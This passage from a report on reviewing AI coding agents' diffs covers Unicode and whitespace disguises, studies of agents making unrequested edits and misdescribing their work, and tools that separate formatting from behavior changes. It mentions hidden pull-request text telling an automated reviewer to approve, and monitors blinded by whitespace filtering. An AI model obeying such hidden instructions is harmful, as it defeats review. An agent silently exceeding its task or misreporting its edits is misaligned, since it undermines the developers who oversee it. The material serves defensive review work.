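+    if user.suspended:
+        return False
```

The old code refuses every suspended user. The new code checks for suspension only if the user is a guest, so a suspended employee gets in. With whitespace hidden, the diff is empty, and a reviewer would reasonably conclude that the edit did nothing.

Spaces can also matter within a line. Suppose a cleanup script deletes the folder `/srv/cache`, and an edit adds a space after `/srv`. The script will now try to delete two folders, `/srv` and `/cache`. GNU diff's `-w` option treats the two versions as the same because it ignores spaces even where one version has none.

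Microsoft describes a similar problem on its developer blog. If someone changes a file's encoding, the rule for storing its characters as bytes, Visual Studio marks the file as modified but shows "0 changes" in the diff. The new encoding can garble accented letters and currency signs in the finished program.

Hiding whitespace is a good way to find the visible edits in a large reformat, but a reviewer who does this for Python, or for any file with multi-line strings, needs to check the spacing separately.

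### What people and models receive

A language model reviewing a diff usually receives the text itself, without a picture of the screen. Each disguise therefore affects it differently:

| Disguise | What a person sees | What a model receives from the raw text |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed display order | Pieces of code in a misleading order | The stored order, with the control characters |
| Look-alike letter | The expected word | A word with a different letter in it |
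| Invisible characters | Nothing, or a blank | The characters |
| Off-screen code | Blank space | The spaces, then the code |

This should give a model an advantage, particularly with off-screen code, since what a model reads isn't cut off at the edge of a window. But a single Cyrillic letter is a tiny part of a long diff, and a model might read the word as the one it resembles. Boucher and Anderson got the idea for their attack from earlier work on this weakness. Their 2021 announcement, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source*, reports that reordered, look-alike and other unusual characters had broken translation systems and toxic-content filters. Those systems were much weaker than current models, and there seems to be no published test of how well current models spot such characters in a diff.

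Invisible text is also a risk because a model may follow instructions that its user can't see. When GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden characters, it said that code can appear one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI". Its notice refers to a security report on the rules files that tell coding assistants how to behave. Similarly, a pull request could hide a note telling an automated reviewer to approve it, and the developer checking that reviewer's work would see nothing unusual.

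Software that processes a file before the model sees it can also hide these tricks. Benedetti and colleagues point out that code-checking tools often standardize spacing and character encodings before they start, which removes the evidence. A monitor that receives diffs with whitespace hidden would miss the Python change above for the same reason a person would. An agent that works from screenshots sees the same misleading text as its user.

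### Defenses and their cost to multilingual text

The simplest defense against reversed text is to ban the control characters from source code. A program that needs to print one can use an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for the character. But a ban makes it harder to write comments that mix Hebrew or Arabic with English, which may need the real controls to be readable. Boucher and Anderson therefore prefer to ban only controls that a comment or string opens and doesn't close, since a closed control can't rearrange the code outside the comment or string.

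Their search suggests that this narrower rule would rarely disrupt work. Fewer than one commit in 100,000 set off an alarm, although almost all of the alarms were false. They suspect that most came from tools that insert the controls incorrectly, which the tools' makers could fix.

Warnings don't block anything, so they disrupt work less, but people can ignore them. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) tells users to ignore the warning if they used the characters intentionally. On a team that writes its comments in Arabic, the banner might appear so often that nobody reads it. Harmless files can also set off warnings. In *Bug Report*, osep_redmine (2023) describes how a no-break space, a common formatting character, in a documentation page's footnote triggered a Bitbucket warning about "malicious results".

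A warning may also cover only some kinds of misleading characters. When a reader pointed Stenberg to GitHub's new warning about hidden text, the reply in *detecting malicious unicode* was that the warning didn't help with look-alikes, which aren't hidden. GitHub said it was working on a fix for those. Another reader wanted text editors to highlight every character outside the basic English set. This would suit a project written entirely in English, but in a project with Japanese comments it would highlight most of the comment text.

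Flagging only names that mix alphabets is fairer to other languages, because a variable name written entirely in Russian would pass. But this check would miss some lookalikes, because some English words, such as "copy", can be spelled entirely with Cyrillic letters.

Banning invisible characters would also affect ordinary writing. Persian uses one to keep certain letters from joining. The characters in Aikido's account of GlassWorm are variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of the character before them, such as a plain heart and a colored one. A project can allow these uses and still catch GlassWorm's method by scanning for long runs of invisible characters, which have no use in normal text.

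Scanning for off-screen code has little effect on any language. Benedetti and colleagues hid a malicious line behind 800 spaces in 100 npm packages, then looked for sudden changes in line length and in the share of blank space. They found 70 of the 100, with false alarms on 73 of 37,462 files, or about one in 500. Many false alarms came from diagrams and pictures drawn with text characters. An attacker who knew about the check could use fewer spaces, so the detection rate might be lower in practice. Turning on line wrapping takes even less effort and brings the code back into view.

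To find look-alike characters, the same researchers counted characters outside the usual set. Only 156 of 41,903 package versions had any, and the false alarms came from mathematical symbols, translations and text probably pasted from another document. But popular npm packages are mostly in English, so a project with an international team would likely have more.

Teams can avoid much of this problem by checking the edit instead of the whole file. Reformatting doesn't require adding Cyrillic letters or invisible characters, so a tool could reject any formatting change that adds them, without flagging Arabic comments and Persian strings already in the file.

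## What coding agents change without being asked

People planned the disguises in GlassWorm and PolinRider, but no such plan is known in the running example, where the developer asked for a date fix and also got a reformatted file and a looser access rule. Researchers have measured how often agents make unrequested changes, and some of their data helps explain why agents make them.

### Refactoring mixed into bug fixes

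In one open-source project, someone asked a coding agent to remove three lines of dead code, and it changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, the agent only had to raise a timeout to stop an unreliable test from failing, but it added so much defensive code that the developers told it to keep its changes to a minimum and remove the rest. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and also examines what agents typically do.

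Researchers examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 issues in Java projects, using three agent frameworks, each combined with 12 language models. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring, so the researchers counted any refactoring in a patch as tangled with the requested change. They found tangled refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches, compared with 36.72% of human developers' patches for the same issues. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, and human developers averaged 1.75.

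The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detection tool recognizes only refactorings such as extracting a variable or moving a class. It doesn't detect re-indentation or rewrapped lines, so these rates leave out most of the changes in the running example's diff.

The share of patches that contained refactoring also depended on the software around the model. With the same 12 models, it was 14.68% for the OpenHands framework, 22.04% for Agentless and 25.85% for SWE-agent.

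Patches with tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjusting for patch size, issue difficulty and several other factors. In one case, the issue required a new version of a method alongside the old one. The agent added a parameter to the old method instead, and the project no longer compiled because other code depended on the original form.

Refactorings that compile and pass the tests but change behavior the tests don't check are more dangerous than those that break the build, because an automated check will reject a broken build even if no reviewer reads the patch. Tian and colleagues found no significant link between refactoring and passing the tests, but they did not look for behavior changes that the tests missed.

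They also built RefUntangle, an automated repair tool that uses a language model to judge whether each refactoring is necessary and safe. It then rewrites the patch to remove unnecessary refactorings and fix the necessary ones that are unsafe. They tested it on tangled patches that had failed to resolve their issues. Averaged over two models, the share that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% of the patches now resolved their issues.

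DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71% of the patches it assessed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged one in 50%. A team that uses a model to identify unnecessary edits will therefore get different results depending on the model.

### Unneeded code from current models

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

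Suppose a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date, but it raises an error instead. An agent fixes this, but also adds a type check and a logging line and renames a variable. The test fails only when the researchers undo the fix, so the other three changes are unneeded.

Most of the patches were for bugs and other issues in Python projects. In those projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but much of the difference was tests. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting.

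The last figure suggests that current agents rarely reformat code while fixing a bug, at least in benchmark tasks. But the researchers counted blocks, and a re-indented function of 200 lines can be a single block, so the figure is a poor guide to how many lines of formatting changes a reviewer would have to read.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. This average gives a patch with one block the same weight as a patch with 20. If we pool all the blocks, about 26% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'.

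Goel and colleagues then checked whether the agents' unneeded blocks had any effect. A language model wrote short programs that called the changed code, and the researchers ran these programs on the code with each block, without it, and on the developers' version.

| Result of the comparison | Share of 3,559 unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| Block changes behavior, and the developers' version behaves as if it had the block | 35.5% |
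| Block changes behavior, and the developers' version behaves as if it lacked the block | 44.6% |
| Block changes behavior, but the comparison with the developers' version is mixed or matches neither | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

Of the blocks that made no difference to the tests, 89% did change behavior. Some raised or suppressed an error on inputs the tests didn't cover. A reviewer therefore can't assume the extra code is harmless.

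In a stricter comparison, the researchers also counted a block as needed if it changed behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. On average, 7.5% of an agent's code blocks were then unneeded, against 3% of a developer's, so agents went from slightly better than developers to worse. But this comparison favors developers, because their patch is the standard and any block in it that changes behavior automatically counts as needed.

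The altered access rule in the running example had nothing to do with the date fix. Goel and colleagues found that roughly 1,600 of 14,591 code blocks were similarly unneeded and lay outside every function the developers had changed. Some of these may be sensible improvements, since nobody has yet asked reviewers which unneeded blocks they would remove.

Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of the Python tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

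### Changes that the description leaves out

An unrequested change is easier to review if the agent mentions it. In the latest version of their study, Horikawa and colleagues found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits by coding agents. Of these refactorings, 36.6% were in 1,882 commits whose messages did not mention refactoring, an average of about ten per commit.

The true share of unannounced refactorings is probably higher, because the researchers counted any message containing keywords such as "fix", "add" or "change" as announcing a refactoring. "Fix month in exported reports" would count, for example. But a developer may have asked for some of the unannounced refactorings, or the agent may have described them in the pull request instead. The commits are from 2025, and OpenAI Codex wrote 89% of them.

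*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares agents' pull-request descriptions with their diffs and finds that the descriptions generally match the code.

 

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also reports that agents tend to string their commit messages together instead of describing the change as a whole. But the overall similarity between a description and its diff is a weak test for whether reformatting hides a behavior change. The description "fix the month and reformat the file" fits nearly all of the running example's diff but omits the one line that matters.

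*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents for clear mismatches between the description and the code changes. Its score checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the pull request changes the types of file it mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. In a validation sample, it caught only 55% of the mismatches that human readers had identified, and about a quarter of its warnings were false, so the true rate may be higher.

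The researchers also read 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or completely mismatched the changes. The most common problem (45.4%) was describing changes that the agent had not made. Descriptions left out significant changes in 22.0% of these pull requests overall, but in 40.5% of the refactorings, where this was the main problem. These omissions matter most here because they can hide behavior changes, and reviewers expect refactorings to keep behavior the same.

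Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of that gap, so reviewers may notice bad descriptions less often than it suggests. Copilot wrote over half of the flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. For Cursor, whose descriptions mostly went wrong by leaving things out, they are 67.7% and 73.3%. Cursor had only 31 flagged pull requests, so that difference could be chance, and it is little evidence that omissions make reviewers less likely to accept a pull request.

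### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Reviewers usually don't explain why they reject pull requests, so their stated reasons may not show how often they catch unrequested changes. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no explanation for the rejection in 67.9% of them.

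Size was the stated reason for eight of the 545 rejections of agents' pull requests and none of the 109 rejections of people's. Seven of the eight pull requests came from Claude Code. In one case the contributor apologized for the large pull request and promised to split it into smaller ones. The difference between agents and people is weak evidence, however. If size also accounted for 1.5% of rejections of people's pull requests, a sample of 109 rejections would still include none for size about one time in five.

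Other studies also find that many rejections have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 35.7% of 353 rejections to a visible failure by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons such as duplicates. The reasons for the rest are unknown. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 600 rejections, the main reason is that reviewers abandoned the pull request. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 14 reasons for rejecting bug fixes, including incorrect fixes, misunderstood requirements and agents that stopped when they hit a usage limit.

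None of these studies can show how often a harmful change gets through, because a reviewer who misses one has no reason to reject the pull request.

### Accident, carelessness, gaming or concealment

The altered access rule could have been an accident, carelessness, an attempt to game a check, or deliberate concealment. The broken builds that Tian and colleagues found look like accidents or carelessness, since a patch that doesn't compile can't pass a check or hide anything. None of these studies measured how often agents get a character wrong when they retype a file, which is the accident most relevant to the access rule example.

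Carelessness is the best-supported explanation for unrequested changes, if it includes well-meant repairs that an agent makes without checking whether anyone wants them. Goel and colleagues traced each unneeded block of code to the step in which the agent wrote it. Agents wrote 83% of this code while constructing the fix and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so most of it was part of the solution the agent presented, not an experiment it forgot to remove.

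Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request. Some agents changed code when asked only a question about it, or added infrastructure or altered the design when given a narrow task. In 39% of these overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted.

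Stating clear limits in the prompt may help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and recorded actions outside their scope, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took such actions in none of the scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. But Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts asking for minimal changes barely reduced the size of patches. The two results are compatible if agents respond better to a specific boundary than to a general request for restraint, in which case an explicit frame condition would work better than "keep it small".

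There is less evidence here of gaming, since none of these studies documents an agent weakening tests or other checks as part of a wider cleanup. The nearest case is a pair of patches that Tian and colleagues excluded from their analysis. An agent had rolled a whole project back to older versions, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. Together, the patches removed 653 labels that mark code as a test. The researchers attribute this to the older version's testing framework, so the removals don't show that the agent was trying to escape the tests.

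The tests that agents added in the study by Goel and colleagues also seem to have been real tests. They caught 68% of the small bugs researchers planted, compared with 77% for the tasks' own tests. However, the benchmark restores its test files before grading, so an agent would have gained nothing by weakening them. The absence of gaming there is weak evidence about how agents behave in projects where their edits to the tests take effect.

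Evidence of concealment would have to show that an agent knew about a change and tried to hide it from the reviewer, and a wrong description alone doesn't show that. In 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early. In about half of those cases, the cause was unclear from the logs. Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes of all kinds became less frequent.

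Model developers have begun to measure misleading summaries. In tests described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the model gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). These results don't show how often either model misdescribes an edit in everyday work, but they suggest that the problem was serious and that training can reduce it.

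Anthropic reviewed incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises. It judged the models' actions misaligned but found no attempt to hide evidence of them. The incidents did not involve edits to a project's code, and Anthropic was assessing its own models.

No study discussed here documents an agent reformatting code to hide another change, but the studies' methods would often miss such a case. For example, Tang and colleagues could include only episodes in which the developer noticed a problem and objected, and a successfully concealed edit would produce no objection.

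### Do people tangle their changes more?

The agents that Tian and colleagues studied included refactoring in a smaller share of their patches than people do. If reviewers have coped for decades with people mixing refactoring into other changes, worrying about agents doing the same may seem odd.

Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which refactoring was more common in agents' pull requests than in people's, at 24.9% against 14.9%. Those figures may include refactoring that someone requested. In results from Goel and colleagues, current agents and people are roughly level on unneeded code, and which group does better depends on the check.

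The number of tangled pull requests from agents depends on how many pull requests they open as well as how often those are tangled. GitHub reported that agents opened 40% of pull requests in September 2026. If the rates from Tian and colleagues held across GitHub, agents would account for about 28% of the tangled ones at that share. They would produce more tangled pull requests than people only if they opened more than about 63% of all pull requests.

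For one developer, the number of tangled patches can rise much sooner. Someone who used to write three patches a week and now reviews twelve from an agent would go from about 1.1 tangled patches a week to 2.6. They would also know less about each one, because they didn't write it.

Few people had reached that pace in 2025. The largest public collection has 932,791 agent pull requests from January to July of that year, or about 4,400 a day. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen et al., 2026) counts 72,189 developers behind them, or fewer than two pull requests per developer per month. Agents have become much more active since then, and the average hides the few developers who use them heavily.

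Reviewers can ask an agent why it changed a line, as they would ask a human author, but its answer may not be much use. Goel and colleagues had 17 models justify every block in their own diffs and drop the ones they couldn't justify. The models dropped only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. An agent asked about the access rule might well defend it confidently.

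The agent's log is a better source for tracing a behavior change. Goel and colleagues replayed the recorded edits and reproduced the final patch exactly in 96.7% of the runs on the Python tasks. A reviewer with such a log could find the step where "less than" became "less than or equal" and see what the agent was doing at the time.

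## Tools that separate formatting from behavior

A reviewer can use an agent's log to find when "less than" became "less than or equal", but only after noticing the line. Several tools make such lines easier to notice by hiding harmless edits. The tools compare the old and new versions in different forms, and each form omits some details, so errors in those details can go unnoticed.

The table shows the results of four comparisons on the 1,200-line example, assuming that the agent split 40 long lines in two and only re-indented the others.

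| What the tool compares | What the reviewer still has to read |
|---|---|
| The lines as they stand | About 2,400 marked lines |
| The lines, ignoring spaces | 124 marked lines |
| Both versions after running the same formatter | 4 marked lines |
| Both versions' syntax trees | 2 differences |

### Comparing text

Ignoring spaces hides the re-indented lines from the diff but keeps the 40 that the agent split. The reviewer then compares 42 edits instead of 1,200, which at five seconds each takes three and a half minutes instead of 100. But the tool also ignores spaces that affect behavior, such as Python's indentation.

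A formatter, a program that rewrites code in a fixed layout, can remove the split lines too. The reviewer runs the same formatter on the old and new versions and compares the results. Both versions come out in a canonical form, with the same indentation and line breaks, so they differ only in the date fix and the access rule.

Comparing the formatted versions of the old and new code will show a difference whenever behavior has changed, as long as the formatter never changes what a program does. Each version behaves like its formatted copy, so if the two copies are identical, the old and new code behave alike. The formatter doesn't have to remove every difference in layout. If it leaves a few, the reviewer reads some harmless lines but doesn't miss any behavior changes.

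Black, a popular formatter for Python, has few style options and mostly ignores how a file was laid out before, but its *Any color you like* mentions exceptions. For example, a comma after the last item of a list makes Black keep the list on several lines. Black's layout also makes later diffs smaller. If a list is too long for one line, Black puts each item on its own line, so adding an item changes only one line.

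The formatter and its settings should come from the team's main branch, because a pull request that changes the settings could change the comparison. A formatter leaves look-alike letters in place, so the reviewer still needs to scan for unusual characters.

Filters can have bugs. Git can color moved lines so that reviewers can skip them, and one setting does this even if the indentation has changed. Wood's *diff --color-moved-ws* fixed a bug that made this setting color some lines as moved when they differed in more than indentation. In Wood's example, the old line had a space between a function's name and the parenthesis after it, and the new line didn't. Git found a rough match and marked the line as moved before checking whether the match was real, so Wood made Git check first.

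The missing space in Wood's example did no harm. But the same mistake could have hidden a space added inside a file path on a moved line, and such a space can make a script delete the wrong folder. A reviewer is unlikely to catch this kind of error, because the color is meant to mark lines they don't need to read.

### Comparing syntax trees

Before a computer can run a program, a parser works out its structure and stores it as a tree. For `doc.level < user.clearance`, the top of the tree is the "less than" operator, with the two values below it. In the edited file, the operator is "less than or equal". The tree leaves out spaces and line breaks, so comparing the trees for the whole file shows only two differences, one in the access rule and one in the date.

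Comparing syntax trees works better than comparing text with spaces ignored when whitespace affects what the code does. If an edit unindents a Python line so that it no longer falls under a permission check, the line moves to a different branch of the tree. The text inside a multi-line string is also part of the tree, so re-indenting it counts as a difference.

After reformatting a file, Black parses the result and checks that the new syntax tree is "effectively equivalent" to the old one. The check takes time, and users can skip it with `--fast`, so a file formatted with Black has not necessarily been checked.

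The word "effectively" allows for three limited cases in which, according to Black's documentation, the trees may differ. One involves docstrings, the descriptions programmers write at the top of functions. Black tidies the spacing inside them, although a running program can read them. This is rarely a problem, but some Python programs build their command-line options from a docstring, and for them the spacing can matter.

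Comments are a bigger gap, because most syntax trees leave them out. Some comments are instructions to other tools, such as one that makes a security scanner ignore the next line. Black's style guide warns that reformatting sometimes moves comments and can break tools that give them a special meaning. An agent could add such a comment, and a comparison of trees without comments would show no difference. A separate diff of the comments would fill this gap and would be short for a pure reformat.

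Black checks only its own changes, so it doesn't protect a team from an agent that reformats a file without running Black. The team can run the same kind of comparison on the file before and after the agent's edit, using the parser in Python's standard library. This is probably the best first check for a change that is supposed to affect only layout, since it takes seconds and reports exactly where the structure changed. It helps less with refactoring, because renaming a variable or moving a function changes the syntax tree even if the program does the same thing.

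### Comparing compiled programs

A compiler discards more of the source than a parser does. It turns each source file into an object file of machine instructions, which usually doesn't need comments or local variable names. If a cleanup leaves the instructions identical, it hasn't changed what the machine does.

In *scripts*, Cooper (2014) added a tool called objdiff to the Linux kernel to separate formatting changes from behavior changes. Cooper was preparing cryptographic drivers for the kernel, and some of the cleanup commits changed more than 90% of the lines. The developer builds the old version and records its object files with objdiff, then does the same for the new version. Objdiff turns each object file into a readable list of instructions, removes the address at the start of each line, and compares the lists with an ordinary diff program.

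An empty result is strong evidence that an edit changed neither the output nor the timing, because the machine runs the same instructions in the same order. A non-empty result is much weaker evidence of a problem, since compilers often translate equivalent code differently. Even line numbers stored for debugging can make object files differ, so Boyd, in *scripts*, changed objdiff to discard them.

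An error can still get past objdiff. Many parts of the kernel are optional, and if the developer builds it without one of them, an edit to that part doesn't change the object files. The build might also fail to recompile a changed file, in which case objdiff compares the old object file with itself. An earlier version of the script deleted each object file after recording it, to force a rebuild, but Cooper removed this step after a reviewer questioned it in the discussion of the patch.

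The third gap is that objdiff's lists can omit the names of functions defined in other files. When a file calls such a function, the object file often leaves a blank in the instruction, which a later step fills in, and stores the function's name separately. Suppose a cleanup replaces a function that wipes memory before releasing it with one that only releases it. If both take the same arguments, the lists from before and after the cleanup can be identical. The program that produces the lists has an option to print the names, which would expose the change, but the script doesn't use it.

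The running example is in JavaScript, which developers don't normally compile into object files. If the file were in C, the two comparisons would usually produce different instructions, so objdiff would show the change to the access rule. For a website, a team could compare the output of a minifier, which strips layout and comments and often shortens local names before publication.

### Recognizing refactorings

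When an agent moves a function to another file, the comparisons above may all report differences even if the move is harmless. *Towards refactoring-aware code review* (2014), an early paper on a different kind of tool, proposes identifying the refactorings in a change automatically so that reviewers can distinguish them from the other edits.

Alves (2015) built RefDistiller, which checks common Java refactorings for missing and extra edits. A missing edit is a step the refactoring needs but the programmer left out. For instance, when the agent extracted the suspension check from `canOpen`, it left out the line that should have returned the result to the caller. An extra edit is a change the refactoring doesn't need, such as the swapped authorization check in the function that moved.

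RefDistiller detected 97% of the errors planted in a collection of refactorings. The rate could be lower for real mistakes, which may not resemble planted ones. The tool also supports only certain types of refactoring, so it can't check a general rewrite.

RAID (Brito and Valente, 2021) helps reviewers read refactorings but doesn't judge whether they are correct. When someone opens a pull request, RAID looks for moved, renamed and extracted code, and adds a button beside each refactoring it finds in GitHub's diff. Clicking the button for a moved function opens a window that shows the old and new copies side by side with the differences marked. With the swapped authorization check, the reviewer would see a short diff of one function instead of a deletion and an addition 200 lines apart.

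RAID finds moved functions by comparing the functions in the two versions. Its similarity score gives more weight to rare words than to common symbols such as brackets (Brito, 2021), so a moved function can still match its old copy after a small edit. This suits code review, because RAID can match a function in which a comparison has changed and then show the reviewer the changed line.

Eight developers at one company used RAID for three months, during which the company's four projects had 325 pull requests. The median number of lines to read fell from 14.5 to 2 for the 32 moves and from 113 to 55 for the 44 extractions. The reduction was proportionally smaller for extractions because the reviewer still has to read the new function.

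Those figures measure reading, and the experiment didn't test whether the developers found more bugs. They clicked the button only 29% of the times it appeared beside a moved function, and the median window for such a move stayed open 3.55 seconds. That may be enough to read two changed lines. When they didn't click, they had to rely on the ordinary diff or skip the function.

RAID's own mistakes seem less worrying because they waste the reviewer's time but don't hide changes. Brito and Valente manually checked the moves and extractions it reported, and ten (13.2%) weren't real. A false match gives the reviewer an odd-looking comparison, and a missed refactoring leaves them with GitHub's usual diff.

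PurityChecker performs a harder task, which is deciding whether a refactoring is pure, meaning that it contains no other changes. It finds the refactorings in a commit and examines how each original statement changed. Xu and colleagues cite an average precision of 95% (the share of refactorings labeled pure that are pure) and recall of 88% (the share of pure refactorings that it recognizes).

The missing 12% would make reviewers read some changes unnecessarily. The more serious error is that if a team stopped reading refactorings that PurityChecker labeled pure, it would miss another change in about one in 20 of them. The precision could also be lower for edits designed to fool the tool, since it was measured on ordinary development.

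Combining PurityChecker with other checks should help. Xu and colleagues used it to select refactorings for their benchmark, and also required the code to compile and pass the project's tests. They then read 200 of these refactorings and found all of them pure. That result would be unlikely if more than about 1.5% of the benchmark were impure.

How an agent divides its work into commits can also affect what these tools detect. Chen and Hayashi (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, describe a developer who copied a class to a new file in one commit and deleted the original in the next. Neither commit contains the whole move, so a tool that examines them separately won't find it. A tool that examines only the combined change can also miss refactorings, because later edits can make an earlier one unrecognizable. In the 32 Java projects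 they studied, combining commits revealed 5.71 new refactorings for every 100 found in single commits, but hid 9.89 of those 100. RAID avoids some of these misses by checking both the individual commits and the whole pull request.

### Running both versions

Unlike the tools described so far, regression tests run the code and check its behavior directly. Projects rerun them to check that old features still work, but existing tests missed about a fifth of the faulty refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer studied.

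Differential testing, the method behind that study, compares the two versions' results, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. Code layout doesn't affect the comparison, so a 2,400-line diff is no harder to test than a four-line one if the testing tool has a list of the functions to test.

The choice of inputs strongly affects whether a tool finds a difference in behavior. In the running example, the versions disagree only if an active user's clearance equals the document's level. If the tool picks both numbers at random from 1 to 5, they match one time in five, and 20 tries will include a match about 99% of the time. If it picks them from four billion possible numbers, 2,000 tries will almost certainly not include a match. Dristi and Dwyer kept their tests realistic by using rules about the type and range of each input and how inputs relate to one another. GPT-4 proposed the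 rules, and people checked them.

A tool also has to run the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that traces which public functions lead to a changed private one and prompts a language model to write tests that call them. It measures how many of the changed lines the tests ran in both the old version and the new one. The old version matters because an edit may delete a check, leaving no line in the new version to run. If the tests missed some lines, the model tries again.

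DiffTestGen found a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. That figure doesn't measure how many hidden changes it would catch, because most of those pull requests were supposed to change behavior, and some of the rest may have had no difference to find. The tool handles only Python pull requests that change at most three source files, which rules out most project-wide reformats. The running example changes one file, but the re-indentation marks every function in it as changed. Comparing syntax trees first would leave the tool with two functions to test.

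When a pull request is meant to change behavior, someone has to decide which differences are mistakes. Testora, a tool presented in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), uses a language model to do this. The model checks each difference against the purpose stated in the pull request's title, description and discussion. One pull request was supposed to let a statistics function accept new kinds of arrays, but it also changed the function's answer for ordinary numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora reported this difference as unintended, after the developers had merged the change without noticing it.

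Testora found 19 such bugs in four large Python projects. It also found 11 changes that had accidentally fixed a bug, including one whose author had called it a "minor refactor". A label can therefore be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. On average, a check took 12.3 minutes and cost $0.003.

Testora was weakest at judging whether a difference was intended. Of 164 differences, 25 were unintended. Testora caught 15 of these and raised about 11 false alarms. A simpler version, which asked the model only whether the difference was intended, caught about 23 but raised roughly 70 false alarms. Pradel used small or older models, so a current model would probably do better.

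Testora also dismisses differences that the model classifies as minor, including changes to error messages. It could therefore dismiss the agent's rewording of "access denied", even though an alarm depends on those words. The description could also mislead Testora if the agent wrote that users should be able to open documents at their own level, because the altered access rule would then fit the stated purpose.

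Putting the formatting in its own pull request mostly avoids these problems, because every repeatable difference in behavior is then an error and no model has to guess what the author intended. If the pull request also included the date fix, the tool would report that too, and someone would have to separate it from the errors.

Some testing tools look for differences in one direction only. *ADAPT* (2026) describes an agent that tries to write tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, which is useful for confirming that a fix works. A formatting change shouldn't alter test results in either direction. A test of the original access rule would pass on the old version and fail on the new one, which is the direction this agent doesn't look for.

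### Proving equivalence

A proof that two versions of a program behave the same can cover every input, including any that tests miss. Translation validation, which researchers developed for compilers, is one way to get such a proof. Proving that a compiler always works is very hard, so a separate program checks each translation after the compiler produces it. The check doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, so it would work equally well if an agent had written the new version.

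For the access rule, the checker can treat the level *l* and the clearance *c* as unknown numbers and ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, whether any active user could get different answers:

(*l* < *c*) ≠ (*l* ≤ *c*)

The solver finds that this is true whenever *l* = *c*, and returns an example such as *l* = 3 and *c* = 3. This gives the reviewer a specific case, in which a user with clearance 3 can now open a level 3 document. If the agent had changed only the spacing, the two sides would always match, and the solver would report that no such values exist.

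Real functions are harder to check for equivalence because they contain loops, call other code and change stored data. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Practical tools often run out of time, or check loops only up to a set number of repetitions, so they can miss an error that appears later.

A proof also depends on how the checker models the programming language. If the checker treats every level as an ordinary number, it will prove that `l < c` and `!(l >= c)` are equivalent. That proof is valid for ordinary numbers, but in JavaScript the two expressions differ when a document has no level. This difference is how a harmless-looking rewrite let users open such documents.

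Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about software, which could make proofs of equivalence easier to produce. A proof checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but someone still has to read the statement that the model proved. If that statement only covers cases where the level and clearance are different, the proof will pass and the access rule will still be wrong. For a pure reformat, comparing syntax trees is simpler, so proofs are most useful for small, important functions that an agent has rewritten.

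### Making the formatting commit again

Reviewers often ask authors to put formatting in a separate commit, but an agent can still slip a wrong character into it. If a formatting tool can produce the same layout, nobody has to trust the agent's version or even read it:

1. Start from the code as it was before the agent's work.
2. Run the team's own copy of the formatter, with the team's settings, and commit the result.
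3. Run the same formatter on the agent's final version, and commit whatever is still different.

In the running example, the first commit has about 2,400 marked lines, but none came from the agent. The second has four, for the date fix and the access rule. The reviewer needs to read only those four lines, two of which show the altered comparison.

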